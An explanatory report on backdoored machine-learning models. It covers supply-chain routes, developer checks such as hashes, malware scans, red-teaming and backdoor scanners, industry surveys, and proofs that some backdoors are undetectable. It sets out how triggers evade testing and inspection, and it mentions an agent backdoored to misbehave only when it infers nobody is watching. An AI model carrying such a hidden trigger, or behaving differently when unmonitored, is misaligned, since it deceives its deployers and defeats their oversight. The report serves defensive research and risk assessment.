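# Machine-learning backdoors that pass developer checks: the evidence on the deployment risk

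## What a model backdoor is and how it reaches production

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Many researchers call the backdoor a trojan. Without the trigger, the model works normally. The trigger can be a phrase in a prompt, a sticker on a road sign, a pair of sunglasses in a photograph or a date. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the problem for image classifiers, at a time when people who lacked the hardware to train a network were paying others to do it or starting from a network someone else had trained. Building on someone else's work has become common practice with language models.

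Suppose a software company wants a coding assistant for its engineers. It downloads an open-weight model, which is one whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) anyone may download, run and modify. The company fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case its own code. It then runs some tests and connects the model to its engineers' editors. The assistant writes sound code for months, until a certain phrase appears in a file that an engineer has open. The next function it writes contains a security hole that whoever tampered with the model knows how to use.

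The company is invented, but researchers take this kind of harm seriously. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, lists models that suggest insecure code among the possible results of tampering with training data.

An attacker wants a backdoored model to have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger. For the coding assistant, that could be the share of ordinary programming tasks it solves. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. If 100 prompts contain the phrase and the assistant writes the flawed code in 95 of them, the rate is 95%. The attacker needs both because developers are unlikely to deploy a model with poor clean accuracy, and a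 backdoor with a low attack success rate is of little use.

Gu and colleagues define both aims formally. The user keeps back a validation set D, which the trainer never sees, and accepts the returned model F only if its accuracy on D, written A(F, D), is at least a threshold a\*. The threshold might come from the user's knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract. Let P(x) = 1 when an input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants a model that meets the threshold but gives a different output from an honestly trained model whenever P(x) = 1. The attacker chooses the wrong output in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong output in an untargeted one. The threshold constrains the model's outputs on triggered inputs only if D contains some, and the attacker chooses the trigger so that it won't. Vassilev and colleagues make this part of their definition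 of a trojan, which requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation because users would otherwise notice.

An attacker free to choose a model's architecture, the layout of its network, could build one network to do the task, another to detect the trigger, and a final stage that picks between them. But the buyer usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to build the trigger detector into the weights of the one network the buyer ordered. An attacker can also tamper with the architecture itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. Reese and colleagues consider architectural tampering easier to catch, because a buyer can compare the layout with the published standard one. A buyer who has no clean copy of the model can't check the weights this way.

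Triggers have also become more abstract. Reese and colleagues describe language models triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science, rather than a fixed string, and an agent that misbehaves only when it infers that no human is monitoring it. Neither trigger is a specific phrase, so neither would appear on a tester's list of phrases to try.

### Malicious files, prompt injection and accidents

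Three other problems look enough like backdoors that news reports and even research papers mix them up.

Microsoft explained in February 2026, when it released research on detecting backdoors, that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file runs when someone loads the model, whatever users type afterwards. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. The coding assistant's backdoor is in the weights. Microsoft likens such a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and a malware scanner would find only a large table of numbers, and no malicious code. The difference matters when counting incidents. Reese and colleagues note that attackers have uploaded models with malicious code to a public repository, but that those models did not rely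 on hidden triggers.

In prompt injection, the attacker leaves the weights alone and puts instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a comment in a source file. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so a model trained without tampering is also vulnerable. Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a backdoor because the coding assistant's trigger phrase could also arrive in a source-file comment. But an injected instruction has to work on a model the attacker hasn't altered, and a person who finds it can often tell what it is meant to do, whereas a trigger may look like nonsense to everyone except the person who trained the model to respond to it. The literature does not always keep the two separate. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) classifies some attacks as backdoors even though they work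 through the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text. Those attacks need no access to training data, and replacing the prompt removes them, so they fit better with prompt injection.

Accidental flaws are harder to distinguish from backdoors. If nearly all the cows in a model's training pictures stand on grass, the model may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans", because an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make an honestly trained model fail, make the distinction harder still. A weakness is a backdoor only if someone intended it, and inspecting the weights cannot reveal intent. A detector may therefore find a dangerous weakness but wrongly attribute it to tampering.

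### The routes in

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control. An attacker who controls training data can add or alter examples, and one who controls the model can change its weights. Who has each kind of control, and how much of it the deploying developer can see, varies widely between routes to production.

Outsourced training gives an attacker the most control over the model. The developer sends the trainer a description of the network, often with the data, and gets weights back. In the setting that Gu and colleagues analyse, the trainer may produce those weights in any way, including by adding examples with false labels, changing the settings of the learning algorithm or writing the weights by hand. The developer can check that the architecture matches its description and test the model on data it kept back, but it cannot see the training run. The attacker could also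 be an intruder rather than the trainer. Researchers from the security company Wiz broke through the separation between customers on AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues, who recount the case, warn that such misconfigurations would let an intruder start modifying other people's models.

When a developer downloads a model, the uploader has controlled the training and the developer receives the file. The developer then has white-box access, which means it can inspect the weights and internal states as well as query the model. A developer who rents a model through an online interface has black-box access and can only send queries and read the answers. Neither kind of access shows the training data. An attacker also doesn't have to build a model from scratch. Reese and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a well-known open-weight model and uploads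 the result under a similar name.

An attacker can also alter an honest author's model before it reaches the developer. Gu and colleagues looked for ways to do this in the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular repository of pre-trained models in 2017. An attacker could edit the wiki page that listed the models, break into the outside servers that held the weights, or swap a file in transit if the server used an unencrypted connection. A published hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, should reveal a swap. But 22 entries had no hash, and one model's hash did not match its file, which none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had forgotten to update the hash, so the mismatch is not evidence of an attack, but it suggests that few users were checking. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the uploader posted. Scripts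 that convert Caffe models into other formats could also carry a compromised model to people who had never used the Zoo.

Adapters are small add-on sets of weights that change a model without retraining all of it; LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common kind. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes an attacker who controls an adapter's weights and training data, but not the provider's base model or the infrastructure that serves it. The attacker advertises the adapter as an upgrade, such as better reasoning in a specialist domain. The hosting platform can remove an adapter after a report, but copies persist in mirrors and forks. The software company could therefore verify that its base model is genuine and still import a backdoor with an adapter for an obscure programming language.

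The company would have only the adapter's weights, its behaviour in tests and the uploader's description to judge it by. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that adapters circulate without any institutional review and that their weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour. Users also merge adapters with one another, and a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor after the merge, according to *The 'Sure' Trap*.

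Data poisoning plants a backdoor by adding or altering training examples. The attacker controls only some of the examples, and an honest developer or supplier does the training. Poisoned examples can enter through the web text used in the first and largest stage of training, the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, or the human ratings used to steer a model towards what people want. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can take over a page after the list is published. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a less direct route for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Developers train agents on recordings of tasks, and an attacker can tamper with the environment where a task is recorded without touching the dataset.

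A developer that trains its own model can inspect any training example, but a very large model has too many for anyone to read them all. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) for training one such model. A company that downloads a finished model often cannot see the training data at all.

Finally, insiders can use legitimate credentials to reach whatever data, training code or weights their jobs give them access to. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. The allegation doesn't include a trigger, and the other insider cases they list are thefts of trade secrets. The deploying developer can check its own access logs and code reviews if the insider is one of its employees, but it has to rely on what the supplier tells it if the insider works there.

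### The argument in six premises

Developer checks are all the tests and inspections a developer runs before deploying a model it did not fully train itself. The argument that backdoored models can pass these checks, reach production and do harm depends on six premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. Developers deploy models whose training they did not control. Documents and surveys on how companies obtain their models bear on this.

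2. Someone in the supply chain can plant a backdoor. Planting experiments show what an attacker can do with a given kind of access, and how hard the access is to get is a separate matter. Vassilev and colleagues pull in both directions. In their chapter on predictive models they call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, since the attacker needs control over training; in the chapter on generative models they say it may be practical, since a small portion of the data can be enough.

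3. The usual checks do not reveal the backdoor. Surveys and company documents tell us which checks are usual. Planting experiments then try such checks on models with a known backdoor, while blind trials give detectors a mixture of clean and backdoored models without saying which is which. Mathematical results address whether any check of a certain kind could succeed even in principle.

4. The backdoor survives later training and conversion. The coding assistant's model went through fine-tuning on company code, and another developer might also compress it or change its file format. The evidence comes from experiments that plant a backdoor, put the model through such steps and measure the attack success rate again.

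5. Someone has the motive and can make the trigger appear. Laboratory work says little here, because the experimenter supplies both. What counts is observation: scans of public model repositories, incident reports and the record of what attackers have bothered to do.

6. The deployed system gives the behaviour consequences. If an engineer reviews each suggestion and the company scans its code for security holes, the flawed function may never ship. If the assistant runs its own commands with nobody watching, the output is already an action. Descriptions of how companies connect models to other systems are the relevant evidence.

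The harm occurs only if all six premises hold for the same deployment. Multiplying their separate probabilities would be misleading because the premises are not independent, and how they depend on each other varies with how the backdoor is planted. A contractor who trains the coding assistant's model is best placed to plant a backdoor, and because they know the customer and perhaps the codebase, they can also plan how the trigger will reach the model and what the flawed code will expose. Someone who poisons a web page needs far less access but cannot know which model will be trained on the page, who will build a product on that model, or whether the trigger phrase will ever reach it. A more common phrase would be more likely to reach the model, but a tester would also be more likely to come across it first.

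## What developers check before deploying a model they did not train

Companies deploy models whose training they did not control. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run production work on Chinese open-weight models, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. These models appeal to companies because they are 60–90% cheaper to run than the American alternatives. The first premise of the argument therefore holds for at least some large firms. Whether the third premise holds depends on what such a firm does between downloading a model and deploying it.

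A careful team could run seven checks: review the supplier, verify the file's hash or signature, scan the file for malware, test the model on held-out data, attack it with hostile prompts, filter whatever training data the team can see, and scan the model for backdoors. There is plenty of published advice about these checks but much less evidence about how many teams run them.

### Supplier review and model documentation

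The first check is mostly a review of documents. The team asks who made the model, which base model it came from and what data went into it, and reads the model card, a document the supplier publishes alongside the weights. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes a scale for grading this work. An organisation scores 0 for supplier control if it does no review, 1 if it sends questionnaires, 2 if it tracks its suppliers and 3 if it reviews them again periodically. A second scale covers provenance, the documented origin and history of a model, its data and its training. It rises from an untracked origin to one that is stated, then documented, then cryptographically signed.

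A review like this can catch careless impostors. If the software company from the earlier example asks where its coding model came from, it may learn that an unknown account uploaded it under a name one letter away from a famous laboratory's. The company also learns whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

But the supplier writes the documentation. NVIDIA, for example, stores data from its own risk evaluations in its model cards. This helps customers who trust NVIDIA's evaluations, but a dishonest supplier could fill in the same kind of card. If someone else had poisoned an honest supplier's training data, that supplier would unknowingly write an inaccurate card. Suppliers also often leave questions about data unanswered. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, wrote that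 suppliers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose the training data and that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process. They added that American, French and other open-weight models have security limitations too.

### Hashes and signatures

Next the team checks that it has the right file. A valid digital signature provides more information than a matching hash because it also shows who signed the file.

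In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance that puts checking a model's origin before any testing. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced the paper as a way for companies to manage open-weight models with a shared taxonomy of risks, evaluations and controls. The taxonomy has five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias) and 30 narrower risk types. For tampered models, Help Net Security quotes the paper's advice to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer originally published. The paper's reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

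Test results describe the particular model file that was tested. Somebody may have fine-tuned, merged or compressed a model before a company downloads it, and Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that such changes can weaken a model's built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks. The company could then learn little about its copy from published safety results for the original, and it could not detect the weakened protections from good scores on its own tasks.

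If a model has no signature, the guidance is to record its integrity as an open risk. A company can do this and still deploy the model. Unsigned models would come up often. People who run models on their own computers commonly use the GGUF file format, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that these files circulate without signatures, build records or any record of who has handled them.

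Some suppliers sign their models. NVIDIA signs each model in its NIM range, which packages models for customers to run, and says it audits the code and weights before release. A customer who verifies the signature knows that nobody has changed the file since NVIDIA signed it, but has to trust NVIDIA's audit that the model was clean to begin with. If the trainer is the attacker, they can give the backdoored model a valid signature. A signature check therefore protects against swapped files and lookalike uploads, but not against backdoors introduced through outsourced training or data poisoning.

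*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) covers software that people produce by describing what they want to a model. It recommends signing and recording the training data as well as the weights, so that a coding platform can verify exactly which version of a model it runs. It also notes that most such coding relies on closed models behind an online interface. Customers of those models have no file to verify, so they must rely on the provider for this check and for the file scan described next. Even when developers have the file, determining what a model is and how people have modified it since its release is still a research question, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

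### Malware and file-format scans

The best-known carrier of malicious code in model files is Pickle, a Python format that can run code during loading. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, therefore scans every upload. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* lists four scans: matching files against known malware, checking for unsafe loading behaviour, analysing the model format with a tool from the company Protect AI, and checking binary files for vulnerabilities with a tool from JFrog.

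A clean result means that these tools recognised nothing dangerous in the parts of the file they examine. *DITTO* (2026), a study of scanners for Pickle files, found two previously unexamined routes of attack that exposed limitations in existing scanners. Its researchers reported them to the affected parties before publication. F5 Labs advises against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee. Microsoft scans the most prominent models in its own catalogue. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models* reports Microsoft's caveat that no scan can detect every malicious action.

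*Inference-Time Backdoors* reports a direct test of Hugging Face's scan, in which researchers uploaded models with altered chat templates. A chat template is text stored with a model that arranges a user's messages into the layout the model expects. The scan of one such model finished without raising a flag, and the researchers then removed all their uploads. This shows that a model with an altered chat template can pass the scan, but it is not evidence about backdoors in weights, because the researchers left the weights unchanged.

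A malware scan is the wrong tool for finding a backdoor in a model's weights, but the wording of scan reports can mislead readers about this. Protect AI's public database of flagged models has a "backdoor" category, which *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes as referring to hidden changes in a model's architecture. A team that reads "no backdoors found" in such a report could easily conclude, mistakenly, that someone had examined the weights.

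### Held-out test data and benchmarks

The team can now run the model, usually on test data it has held back, and compare its results on public benchmarks. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* tells customers to go further and test any model as part of the complete system they are building.

Safety benchmarks are also becoming more standard. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of evaluations and training tools developed with Microsoft and other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that a public leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, has adopted a taxonomy written by Microsoft and NVIDIA and tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. A backdoored model can handle both kinds properly if none of the requests contains the trigger.

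Suppose a fraction p of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, and the team tests n of these inputs, drawn independently. The chance that at least one tested input contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because each input lacks it with probability 1 − p. For small p, the team must test about 3/p inputs to have a 95% chance of including the trigger.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 test inputs include it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
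|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1% | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 0.001% | about 3 billion |

An attacker who chooses the trigger phrase can make it much rarer than one in a million. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is one particular sequence of three. There are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token sequences. A prompt of 200 random tokens would have about a 1.6 in a trillion chance of containing the trigger, so the team would need almost 2 trillion prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it. At a thousand prompts a second, that would take 60 years.

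This calculation treats prompts as random tokens. In practice, people type common phrases far more often than that and almost never type meaningless strings, so a meaningless string is an even safer choice for the attacker than calculated.

However, Microsoft's researchers found that backdoors in language models are "fuzzy": partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and in some models a single token from it is enough. If one particular token out of 50,000 will do, the number of random prompts needed to trigger the backdoor falls from 2 trillion to about 750. This suggests that some backdoors are less well hidden than their designers intended. But it helps only teams that test with random text, since a rare token may still hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

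Even when a test input contains the trigger, someone has to notice the bad output. In the earlier example, the trigger appears in one input in a million. If it makes the coding assistant write flawed code 95% of the time, and a reviewer spots the flaw one time in ten, the chance that any given input exposes the backdoor falls to about one in 10.5 million. The team then needs about 32 million inputs for a 95% chance of catching it.

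Automatic scoring may detect even less than a reviewer. Coding benchmarks usually run the model's code to check whether it works, so a working function with a security hole passes. Even if the flaw made one answer in 10,000 fail, accuracy would drop by only 0.01 percentage points, and no one would investigate.

A team that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the kind it tested. This is reassuring about accidental faults, because the deployed model will receive roughly the same kind of inputs. The reassurance doesn't extend to backdoors, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears and may send it to the deployed system every day, even if it appeared in none of the tests.

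Accidental discovery of a backdoor is more likely after launch. If a trigger appears in one in a million requests, a service that handles ten million requests a day would receive it about ten times daily. Microsoft and NVIDIA's paper states that checks before deployment reduce problems without eliminating them, and recommends continued monitoring.

### Red-teaming

Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, whereas ordinary tests sample typical inputs. VPN Central reports that Microsoft put the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through red-teaming, safety evaluations, automated assessments of its behaviour and security reviews before listing it in its catalogue.

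Cisco's security researchers ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models from suppliers including Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. The weakness appeared in models from many suppliers, with no suggestion that anyone had tampered with them. Red-teaming of this kind is useful before a public release, but it measures how easily a user can talk a model out of its safety training, and a backdoored model might resist such attempts as well as any other.

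A red team could also search for triggers by trying dates, company names or odd strings, but it would get little guidance. Someone trying to persuade a model to misbehave can see it begin to comply and keep pushing in the same direction, but a near miss on a trigger may produce a normal answer, except in the models where Microsoft found that fragments of the trigger work. Triggers that depend on a whole topic, or on whether the model infers that a human is watching, would require a different kind of search. If a red team finds no backdoor, the value of that result depends on how good its guesses about the trigger were, and most red teams are looking for other problems.

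### Dataset filtering

A team that downloads a model can usually filter only its own fine-tuning data. The software company could clean its own code thoroughly and still inherit a backdoor from the model's original training.

A filter checks training examples for problems such as wrong labels, repeated strings or examples unlike the rest. A pass means that the remaining data contains nothing the filter can detect. How many poisoned examples it removes depends on how much they stand out. For example, if 200 of a million examples are poisoned, a filter that discards the strangest 1% removes 10,000 examples. These include about two of the poisoned ones if they look as ordinary as the rest, and all 200 if they are all conspicuous.

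Researchers have disagreed about how well defences against poisoning are understood. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, concluded that the field lacked controlled comparisons. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) described these defences as well understood compared with defences against most other attacks, at least in the trade-off between how strong an attack is and how easy it is to detect. The two judgements are compatible, because researchers can know that heavier poisoning is easier to detect without knowing which filter works best on a given dataset, which is what a company choosing a filter needs to know.

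### Scans for backdoors

The last check is the only one designed to find the backdoor itself. Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, searches them for strings that act like triggers, and returns a ranked list of candidates. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor and no further training of the model. The blind trials test how accurate such detectors are, but the limits Microsoft states already show that a model can pass the scan and still contain a backdoor.

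The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a company rents through an online interface. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Microsoft names open-ended generation of insecure code as a harder case, and the backdoor in the coding assistant works this way. The published tests covered language models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Companies can already download larger models, including three of the eight that Cisco tested, which have 20, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Microsoft advises using the scanner alongside other defences.

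A clean scan is therefore evidence against the kind of backdoor the scanner can find. It provides more assurance than any of the other six checks, but it falls well short of proving that the model has no backdoor.

### What law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attack. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and what the Act calls model poisoning, meaning tampering with pre-trained components. A company that sells a high-risk system built on a downloaded model therefore cannot leave the security of that model entirely to whoever trained it. However, the article does not prescribe a test for backdoors, and "where appropriate" leaves much to judgement.

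The duty also does not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and industrial machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Alation (2026), a data-management vendor, gives the same 2028 date in its compliance guide. An in-house coding assistant would normally fall outside both groups, so the duty might never apply to the company in the example.

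American guidance is mostly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that describes poisoning attacks and possible defences, as well as an AI Risk Management Framework, but neither is binding. In May 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies issued advice on securing the data used in AI systems. They treated poisoned data as a main risk and recommended tracking where data comes from and verifying it with hashes and digital signatures.

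Firms that sell to the US government face firmer rules. Alation reports that an acquisition rule of the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, assigns contractors different roles depending on whether they build, host or configure a model. Each role has documentation duties taken from the NIST framework, and a contractor that misidentifies its role risks losing the contract. The rule makes the first check, the paperwork, a legal requirement, but it doesn't require contractors to look for triggers.

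### What firms report doing

The evidence on what developers do is older and more limited than the guidance. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, which doesn't match its findings.) Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" and that the real threats were phishing and malware.

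When Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which single attack would hurt it most, ten chose poisoning, four chose backdoored models and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. The zero is weak evidence that organisations were unconcerned about supply-chain attacks, because each could pick only one attack and a backdoored model is often a supply-chain attack. The counts for all attacks also add up to 29 for 28 organisations, so they are approximate. The sample probably makes industry as a whole look better prepared than it is, because 22 of the organisations worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and none was a start-up.

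Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners two years later. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. Some respondents had met poisoning or evasion attacks in practice, but they worried more about ordinary security threats such as botnets and poor access control. The number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. If that still holds, exposure is unlikely to prompt checks for backdoors, because the victim of a successful backdoor doesn't notice the attack. This sample, too, probably leans towards the well informed, since nine people whom the researchers approached declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them.

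Both surveys date from before companies routinely built products on downloaded language models, and the newer surveys answer narrower questions. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) found no correlation between a background in machine learning and concern about its security, so the people best placed to choose a model may be no more worried about tampering than others. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. It asked how comfortable they felt running four short scripts with different safety settings, and whether a hub's security scanners would change their answer. Its researchers call the results only indicative because of the number of participants, and the questions measure how much people trust a download rather than what their employers check.

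Backdoored models may go unchecked because developers and providers each expect the other to check them. Kumar and colleagues found that organisations held their suppliers responsible. One respondent used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust models, and many security analysts assumed that the big companies' software had already survived this kind of attack. Providers, in turn, leave the judgement to customers. According to VPN Central, Microsoft tells customers to decide for themselves whether to trust a model's supplier, as they would with any third-party software library.

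The most direct evidence of what developers do comes from their code. Nguyen and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for programs that used any of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as unsafe in Protect AI's database. Most of the flags concerned how the files load or are built, not hidden behaviour in the weights. The researchers found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories. The models had also spread into 419 fine-tuned descendants, 185 software packages and over 1,200 deployed applications. One sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 repositories, five of which shipped it inside software packaged for production.

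The researchers then searched 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, for recurring patterns in how programs handled these models. None of the patterns they found included code that verified where a model came from or cleaned it before use. Developers often switched off the available safety settings or relied on permissive defaults.

This is weaker evidence about companies than it first appears, because public repositories include student projects and abandoned experiments. A search for recurring patterns would also miss careful verification if only a few programs do it. A firm might verify a model once, when it copies the file to an internal store, and leave no trace in the application's code. Some of the programs may be older than the warnings about the models they use. Even so, these models were easy to check, because a developer could look them up by name in a public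 database that had flagged them. A model with a backdoor in its weights would probably not be flagged this way.

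## Mathematical results on undetectable backdoors

Experiments can show which backdoors a particular check misses, but someone may later invent a better check. A mathematical proof can show that no check of a given kind, including ones not yet invented, can detect a backdoor, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

The proofs concern different tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether a given model has one. Reconstructing a backdoor means working out its trigger rule well enough to tell which inputs would set it off. Removing a backdoor means obtaining a model, or at least individual answers, that the attacker no longer controls. For example, a company that discards a suspect model and trains its own on clean data removes any backdoor without learning whether there was one.

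### What "undetectable" means in a proof

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the definition of an undetectable backdoor that later work builds on. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could then sell applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits in an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves it.

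The definition compares two ways of producing a model. The honest procedure, Train, takes the data and returns a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker's procedure, Backdoor, returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. A third algorithm, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that h̃ puts in the opposite class. The trigger is a small change that the attacker computes for each input, unlike the fixed phrase that triggered the coding assistant.

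Now suppose a detector T receives one model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is

|Pr[T(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[T(h) = "backdoored"]|,

or the detection rate minus the false positive rate. A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 55 percentage points. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, n. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, whatever the power. A detector could still succeed by trying every possible key, but that would take exponential time.

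The definition has a black-box version, in which T can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which T also gets the weights. In both versions, an undetectably backdoored model must score about as well as an honest one on held-out data, because measuring that accuracy is itself an efficient test. In both, a backdoor is also undetectable only in comparison with a specified honest training procedure, Train, and the choice of Train is disputed in later work.

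### Backdoors that no amount of testing finds

The black-box theorem uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones.

The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by a few spare digits z. In the bank's case, m could be the substance of the application and z its insignificant digits. The backdoored model runs both the ordinary classifier and a signature check. If z is a valid signature of m, the model changes the classifier's output. Otherwise, it returns that output unchanged.

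A tester who found any input on which the two models differ would therefore have forged a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist.

This goes further than the earlier calculation about random prompts, because the theorem also covers testers who search cleverly, choosing each query based on earlier answers. An almost-correct signature is invalid, so a backdoor of this design need not have the fuzzy triggers that Microsoft found in language-model backdoors. Catching the attacker once doesn't help much either, because a bank that discovered a manipulated application still couldn't produce another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

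The weakness is that the signature check sits in the weights, where Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, judge it easy to discover by inspection. An inspector could then detect the backdoor but still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. Some signature schemes fit into four layers, so a model with more than four would not need to become deeper to hold the check.

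Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. This holds for any training objective and any number of steps. But such a network would be conspicuous in practice, because a software company that fine-tuned its coding model on its own code would notice that the model had learned nothing.

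### Backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It concerns random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers that training never changes. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from the normal distribution. The notation ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying each number in that list by the matching entry of the input x and adding up the results. Each bᵢ is a random shift. Training chooses only the final weights wᵢ.

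The attacker runs this method on the customer's data but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts the quantity inside each cosine by about half a period. This flips the sign of every term in the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Detecting the backdoor would require telling the attacker's random numbers from honestly generated ones. Earlier researchers proved that this is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have closely studied the assumption that such problems are hard, and they rely on it to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A detector for this backdoor would therefore break that assumption.

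The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so the customer could supply the data, demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, and still receive a backdoored model. To rule this out, the proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more in one secret direction. Detecting the backdoor is then as hard as the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. Eggen and colleagues point out that a detector's advantage shrinks to zero in this case but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

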